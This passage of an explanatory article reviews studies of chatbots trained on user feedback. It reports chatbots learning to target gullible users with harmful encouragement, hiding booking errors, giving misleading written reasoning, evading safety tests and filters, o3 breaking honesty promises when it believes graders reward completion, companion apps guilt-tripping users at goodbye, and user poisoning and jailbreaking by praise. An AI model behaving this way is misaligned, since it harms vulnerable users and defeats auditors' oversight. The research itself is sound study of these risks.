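An auditor would find this much harder to detect than a chatbot that treats everyone badly. Suppose a company has 10,000 therapy conversations, and the chatbot gives harmful encouragement only in the 200 that involve gameable users. Those users press thumbs up, and the people in the other 9,800 conversations have nothing to report. Someone who reads 100 conversations at random will find two harmful ones on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. The invented update in the previous section happened to shift harm towards users who seldom complain. Here the training itself causes the shift, because it rewards harmful encouragement when users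 approve of it.

The notes might have made this too easy by telling the chatbot who was gullible. The researchers tried other versions with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than it had learned to exploit the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

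In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A company therefore can't prevent targeting just by keeping labels such as "vulnerable" out of a chatbot's memory. The chatbot can target users based on any detail that correlates with liking bad advice, and users may reveal such details in conversation.

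### Why the tests and safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, sometimes after being told what the user thinks the answer is. In the other, it comments on a poem, argument or solution, sometimes after being told that the user likes it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences and software scores them for offensive language.

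Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. With 2% gameable users in the therapy setting, there was no difference. The quiz questions didn't trigger the behaviour the model had learned for dependent patients with a craving, because nothing in them suggested it was talking to one. The toxicity test doesn't measure this behaviour, since a chatbot can congratulate someone on their gambling in polite language.

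The tests missed the behaviour even though it carried over easily to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to another setting. For instance, a model trained on risky advice also lied about bookings.

Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much. The researchers mixed in examples from public collections of safe and harmful answers, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot remained about as harmful but did better on the tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that its safeguard had worked.

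The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-downs. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, they removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

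In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot talked customers out of booking instead. This happened even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

A judging model was more useful for auditing. It could recognise the blatant harm in the therapy and political settings when given conversations like those used in training. A company has such conversations, but an outside tester usually doesn't.

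The chatbot's written reasoning could also mislead an auditor. When the researchers asked the therapy chatbot to write down its reasons before answering, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. For example, it told a restaurant owner who was trying to quit methamphetamine that he needed a small dose to get through the week, and reasoned that this would help him keep his job.

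### Simulated users and small models

These results show that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They concede that it is unrealistic to have a booking tool that always fails and to assume that users who take a risk will be happier with the chatbot. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, since it's plausible that at least a few real users reward bad advice.

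That is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't account for how ratings reach the company. In the simulation, unlike in real use, every conversation got a score, and the highest-scoring ones always entered the training data. The chatbot will have much less to learn from if dependent users rarely press the thumbs-up, or if the signs that distinguish them are spread over many conversations. It could learn faster if they press it more than other users do.

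Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the user in every setting except risky advice, so in most of the experiments the chatbot was trained on feedback from a copy of the model it started as. Some of what it learned may reflect that model's preferences rather than people's.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They instead cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which human subjects had a few minutes to judge whether answers were correct. The study reported that training made models better at convincing the subjects, but no better at the tasks.

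That support has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced many of the study's findings to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had himself relied on the result as one of the two lead authors of the Williams study. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is evidence that real ratings can push a model towards flattery, but not that a model will learn to single out vulnerable users.

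Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small and old. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), more than three times the size of the Llama model. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined size more closely by training 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, and measured how much more harmful each model became towards the gameable ones.

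Larger models were less harmful in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more harmful in the risky advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The difference between therapy and risky advice is surprising, since in both a chatbot responds to a user who is considering doing something harmful.

To explain why larger models were worse in the advice setting but safer in the therapy setting, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Once they told the chatbot it was a therapist, larger models were no longer clearly worse. After they also added notes on the users' vulnerability and removed differences in writing style between the two groups, larger models were safer, much as in the therapy setting. Larger models appear to take more care when told explicitly that care is needed, but they also appear to be better at detecting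 that a user wants validation and supplying it. A general-purpose chatbot has more in common with the advice setting, because it hasn't been told it's a therapist and has to judge users by how they write.

Safety training gave some protection. In the therapy setting, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harm. But the protection was hard to measure in advance. Three chatbots from one family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all treated the two groups the same at the start. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model was more harmful than the other two.

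Most safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test did so for risky advice, where models with safer scores became less harmful (a correlation of −0.87). For therapy, safer scores on this test were weakly correlated with more harm (0.31).

The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a harmful reply could win only if it was among the five the model wrote. In the KTO loop, one unusual reply among 160 conversations could enter the training data if it scored well. Training directly on thumbs clicks is closer to the KTO loop, because a company usually has many prompts with one rated reply each. OpenAI's method scores several replies to each prompt, so it is closer to the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues.

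Eshuijs and colleagues also found that replies can earn approval without being harmful. In the therapy and advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to get higher ratings, and a chatbot can ask questions without encouraging anything dangerous. But they too relied on simulated users, and a second model's ratings of the same replies often differed from the first's. Their models were also too small to show what happens in the largest ones. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied OpenAI's more capable o3 during a training run without safety training. As the run went on, o3's behavior depended more on what it believed its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewarded. A late version broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% if it believed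 the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

### Is ordinary feedback too noisy?

In these simulations, the models learned readily from feedback, with undesirable results. Researchers who work with real conversations disagree about whether the feedback in them is clear enough for a model to learn much from it.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains everyday use of OpenAI's GPT models, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. Few users filed anything like a report, so the researchers looked for implicit signals in what users wrote next, such as rephrasing a request, asking for clarification or pointing out a mistake. In just over 100 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages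 contained feedback, most of it negative.

Finding these messages automatically was difficult. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were identified correctly, and it found only 36% of the feedback messages that the researchers had marked. So some of the noise in the training data came from detection errors rather than from the users.

Praise had a different problem, because training on some of it would reward a chatbot for giving in to improper requests. Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of 1,000 requests from each collection that had drawn praise, along with 1,000 that had drawn complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. Those that drew praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read them, they found users thanking chatbots for not refusing. In LMSYS, many were using praise to encourage the chatbot to break its safety rules,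 or "jailbreak" it. Users could also corrupt the ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single hostile user could shift a feedback-trained model's answers to everyone else. This resembles the coordinated false flagging that social platforms face.

Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to see whether user feedback improved them. The first method, KTO, used only whether the feedback was praise or a complaint, not what the user had said. In the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer, and the small models learned to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. The table shows the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder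 requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

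KTO helped Mistral, which started from a low level, but hardly changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and slightly lowered its WildBench score. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved results on MT-Bench's short questions but worsened them on WildBench's hard requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since answers written without the complaint also helped.

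In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such disappointing results come largely from how researchers score the answers. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and asked two models to improve the criticized answers, once with the feedback and once without it. A third model then checked whether each new answer addressed the user's complaint. With feedback, the share that did rose from 70% to 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

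When Don-Yehiya and colleagues simply asked an AI judge which of the two new answers was better, it often missed the repair. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Models were worse at judging repairs that they couldn't make themselves. The judge also seemed to favour stylistic changes, such as formatting, while the answers written with feedback made more substantive changes.

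The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. When people checked 63 of the third model's verdicts on whether an answer had dealt with the complaint, their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third model also saw the complaint when it checked the answers, which favours an answer written to address it. If some of its verdicts were wrong, the judge may have been right in some of the cases where it seemed to miss a repair.

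In a second experiment, the researchers put deliberate errors into answers to 500 difficult questions. This experiment is more reliable because kappa was 0.81 and the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. Feedback also helped here. The judge preferred the answer that had fixed the error 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 55% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the evidence that AI judging is weak does not depend on the doubtful verdicts.

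Even an accurate complaint may be unsuitable for training if it applies only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the chatbot should change that recipe, but it shouldn't make everyone's pasta vegan. The researchers used a model to select feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 47.9% of the feedback. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions.

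The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues changed the models themselves and tested them on new questions, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise particular answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but have not tested this. Their results better support using complaints for auditing than for training, since a complaint can lead staff to a fault that an AI reviewer would overlook.

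### What a complaint adds to a downvote

Suppose a user asks for a database command that deletes inactive accounts, and the chatbot explains its answer clearly but gives a command that deletes every account. A thumbs-down could be about the command, the length of the explanation or the tone. Training on that rating with KTO would make the entire reply less likely, including the parts that were right, and the rating would not show what the chatbot should write instead. If thousands of users downvoted the same mistake in different replies, training might isolate it, but it could easily miss a rare mistake. A comment such as "this deletes everyone, not just inactive accounts" identifies the problem directly.

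Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much detailed feedback helps models repair deliberate errors. They varied the amount of feedback and measured the share of errors each model repaired.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, saying only that the answer was wrong brought roughly a third of the improvement that explaining the fix did. Even this may overstate the value of a downvote in training. A model told during a conversation that its answer is wrong can reread the answer and look for the mistake, whereas KTO only changes how likely the model is to write that answer again.

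Companies could train on the wording of complaints more directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses one model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the user's next message. In the database example, the teacher's input would include the user's report of the mistake, so it could steer the student away from the faulty command while leaving the explanation alone. The method produced almost no training signal when the user's next message was unrelated to the reply. This reduces one kind of noise, but a gameable user could still ask for more encouragement and get it.

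A user's wording can also show what they are unhappy about. A customer who gives a thumbs-down after learning that a booking failed may be annoyed at the failure or at the assistant. If the customer writes "please try again tonight", the company has no reason to conclude that the assistant should have withheld the error.

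## Experiments on people: comfort, harm and leaving

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful replies. Real people might object when a chatbot flatters them into a mistake, or leave once they stop enjoying the conversation. Several experiments have tested this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to a period without one. These experiments relied mainly on rating scales, so we can only infer from the ratings how often people would have clicked thumbs-down.

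### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read either a sycophantic reply that endorsed the person's behaviour or a critical one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight turns.

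In the imagined disputes, the sycophantic reply increased participants' belief that they were in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. It reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. In the live chats, belief in being right rose by 25% and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

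Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Counts of thumbs-down ratings and returning users would probably have favoured the sycophantic chatbot. Session length would not have differed, because the live chats had a fixed number of turns. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so they wouldn't have thought to report flattery.

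The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm than the live chats, because the forum's verdict gives some indication of who was at fault. Nobody knew this in the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so its criticism, rather than the other chatbot's flattery, could explain part of the difference.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a chatbot that took no side. In a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person no more after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. This fits the idea that criticism accounts for some of the earlier effect, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

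The main trial lasted three weeks and assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, chosen because uncritical support could do some damage. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood after their sessions than the neutral group and found the conversations more helpful. But they became less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and they did not spend less time with other people. A company that looked only at ratings after each session would have picked the sycophantic chatbot, and any complaints from these users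 would have been about their friends rather than the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### How much flattery people want

People don't reward unlimited flattery, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

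The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the participant's leaning than one against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

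With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between supporting and opposing arguments grew to 59 points and choices converged less. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Here the worse version also got the lower ratings, so a company that counted thumbs-down votes might have decided not to release it.

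These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the comparisons differ. An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot can be better than no advice but worse than a critical adviser. A company could use the ratings to detect that its chatbot had become more sycophantic than people like, but not to detect the sycophancy that people already accept.

### Staying after saying goodbye

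Companion apps offer a direct test of whether people stay because they are content. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to play the user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support wellbeing, never used it.

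The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five kinds of pressure. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same ways and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines results from both experiments. Its last column covers only participants who wrote back after a pressured goodbye, in a sample of 250 conversations.

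| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Objected when writing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | – |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 4% |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 33% |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 11% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 6% |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 21% |

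Judged by session length, all five tactics were improvements, and the hook kept people about six times as long as the neutral goodbye. But enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they felt, and the extra messages were associated with anger for every tactic and with curiosity for the hook. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so the analysis can't prove that the feelings came before the extra messages. Their messages are more direct evidence. In the 250 conversations, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

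Complaints would have exposed some of the tactics. A third of the people who replied to Jessie's imaginary arm-grab objected to it, and people who read the exchange were far more inclined to quit. The needy reply lengthened the session but also raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70. A company that tested it for a week might see only the longer sessions.

Neither measure would have detected the hook, which kept people longest but drew the fewest objections and did not raise their intention to quit. De Freitas and colleagues tested the hook again with another 1,160 people and found that it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Those who received the hook expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who received a neutral goodbye.

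The figures for quitting come from people who imagined using an app, so they may not predict what attached users would do. Most people also leave without saying goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell.

### Does continued use show benefit?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial of how chatbot use affects loneliness, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so a company that wanted people to spend more time with its chatbot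 would have chosen the expressive voice.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. Because time spent depends on both the chatbot and the user's life, it is a poor measure of either.

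This also complicates the comparison between voice and text. The researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. But the voices made people chat for longer. Six minutes a day is ordinary for someone using the expressive voice, but only an unusually keen text user types for that long. Matching people on time therefore compares different kinds of people and undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

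*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the trial's preregistered questions, which concern the assigned voices and topics rather than heavy use. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness could have come from the season. Evidence from outside trials is no clearer. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness.

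*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned to have their access to AI assistants blocked for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw others in person more often. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

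These effects are small, and giving up AI did not significantly change mood or overall wellbeing. Participants also knew they had given it up, which may have influenced their answers. But the result suggests that both complaints and engagement may miss some harms. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and its replies may have been good. Some said that during the break they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. If the harm came from ChatGPT replacing those conversations, users would have had no bad message to report.

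Loneliness fell more during the break among people who had held their accounts longer, but daily use did not predict who would benefit most. A company that judged its product by how long customers stay would have counted these long-standing users as successes, even though they benefited more from stopping.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can want a chatbot more while liking it less. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. On 100-point scales, people found the friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Moderately friendly versions appealed to people most, and the friendliest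 one put them off.

After a month, the friendlier versions had not measurably improved emotional or social health. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the friendlier versions produced one additional such case for every 23 people. These users could keep coming back, and a session-length metric would not distinguish them from people who were enjoying themselves.

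Some chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of the Flourish app, found that students' loneliness fell slightly more over a semester with the app than without it. The app encourages people to do things with others, such as expressing gratitude, which may explain the benefit. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and another in which daily texting with a person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. An hour on an app could therefore help someone, or replace something more helpful, such as contact with another person.

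### Useful replies that people dislike

Discomfort can also make a good reply look bad. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the ordinary version no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

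When 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions, they liked the objective version least. Its average rating for respect was 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version. Its average for satisfaction was 3.8, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version. Thumbs-downs would probably have counted against the objective version, even though it was the most accurate. Session length would not have shown the difference, since people exchanged about as many messages with each version.

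It is less clear whether the objective version helped these people. They ended 14% of their discussions with it less sure of their opinion, compared with 4% for the ordinary version, but on a contested policy that may or may not be an improvement. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests, so their results do not show whether people disliked the objective version when it was right. Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence of useful discomfort, because the people who gave the critical advice lower ratings were also more likely to admit fault.

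If people come to appreciate a useful but unpleasant reply, a company could ask for ratings later. Kirk and colleagues found some support for this. In the first session, people found the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4, because the friendlier ones had become less engaging and the colder ones more so. A company that used only first impressions would have overestimated how much people preferred the friendlier chatbots.

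The wording of the question mattered too. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. People initially liked the chatbot more in emotional conversations, but over the month they rated these conversations as less helpful than political ones. Those who discussed emotional topics also ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Here, asking whether the chatbot was helpful gave a better indication of the worse outcome than asking whether it was likeable. But asking about helpfulness would not have worked in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful throughout the three weeks.

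### Rating tone and content separately

Penalising discomfort risks training a model to avoid hard truths. In the earlier example, a user gives a thumbs-down to the correct news that a business plan will lose money. A model trained to avoid thumbs-downs can improve its score by giving such news more kindly or by leaving it out. When the user dislikes the news itself, leaving it out will score better than any careful wording. Refusals pose the same problem, because someone who wants a forged doctor's note will be unhappy however politely the chatbot declines.

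One reply to this argument is that a company can collect separate ratings for tone and content. The table illustrates this with invented scores out of 5.

| Reply about the business plan | User's overall rating | User's rating of tone | Independent check of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct and kind | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| False and kind | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Training on the overall rating favours the false reply. If the company instead adds the scores for tone and accuracy, the correct and kind reply scores highest with 9 points, ahead of the blunt one with 7 and the false one with 6. Someone other than the user has to score accuracy, because a user who knew the plan would fail would not have needed to ask. The false reply also gets the best score for tone, because people find it hard to judge a message's tone separately from whether they welcome the message. It would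 be safer to reject inaccurate replies first and use tone only to choose among the rest.

People can make such distinctions to some extent when asked. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people rate uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. They recognised the chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic, whose ratings differed much more on uncritical agreement (2.17 standard deviations) than on excitement (0.46).

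However, a kinder tone may not make criticism welcome. In one of their experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both the content of the reply and its style, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, whether they would return, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People responded mainly to whether the reply took their side. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effects of tone and agreement, because their instructions changed both together.

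Complaints about tone could make sycophancy harder to notice. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted their position to the user's or kept their own. Among the 224 participants, adapting reduced trust in the complimentary chatbot but increased it in the neutral one. If users complained about excessive compliments and the company trained the chatbot to stop giving them, it could keep agreeing with users and they would trust it more.

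Training a model on tone can also change its accuracy, even when the ratings separate the two. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used instructions for warmer replies that would reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every fact the same. The models trained to be warm still became less reliable and more sycophantic. A company that trains on ratings of tone would therefore have to retest the model's accuracy, including with users who push back.

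## What happened when companies acted on user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have all trained models on real users' reactions and then tested the resulting models on the public. Each company got more of the reactions it wanted, but also found that its model had learned an unwanted way of getting them.

### Hearts in Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general chatbot, Meta AI, to get more heart reactions. Users can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart emoji, which they do for about one reply in a thousand.

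The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. They compared retention with the share of first-day replies that received each reaction, adjusting for how much people used the chatbot that day.

| Reaction on the first day | Odds ratio for staying, per 10-point rise in the reaction's share |
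|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 30% of users would otherwise have stayed, a ratio of 1.08 raises that to 31.6%, and a ratio of 0.93 lowers it to 28.5%. These differences are small, even though ten points is a large change in behaviour (two extra hearts from someone who received 20 replies). They are also correlations, and someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

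A thumbs-down predicted that a user would leave about as well as a heart predicted that a user would stay, so Meta had little reason to choose the heart over the thumbs-down based on retention alone. Han and colleagues also wanted a signal that was plentiful and easy to interpret, and they noticed that users tended to give hearts to encouraging replies.

The reward model's training data contained a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. The labels therefore didn't distinguish a reply that disgusted its reader from one that a reader found perfect but was too busy to react to, or one whose reader didn't know the heart existed.

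The reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It also predicted how often users overall would give hearts. The researchers took ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to attract heart reactions and scored their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried each version.

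A forecast that good lets a company reject an unpopular version before releasing it to anyone, but it covers only popularity. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The researchers then trained three chatbots with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. They randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each chatbot received at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with the company's own tests. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgements.

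| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even the larger gain, 28%, amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain may be partly due to chance, because the lower end of its margin of error is close to zero. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The larger gain is too big for chance to explain easily.

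The chatbot changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Its replies stayed about the same length. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone matters most to users and where harms that users enjoy are also most likely.

The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It offset most of the problem, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point at both weights.

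The most heavily trained version of the chatbot also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, with sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot said goodbye every time.

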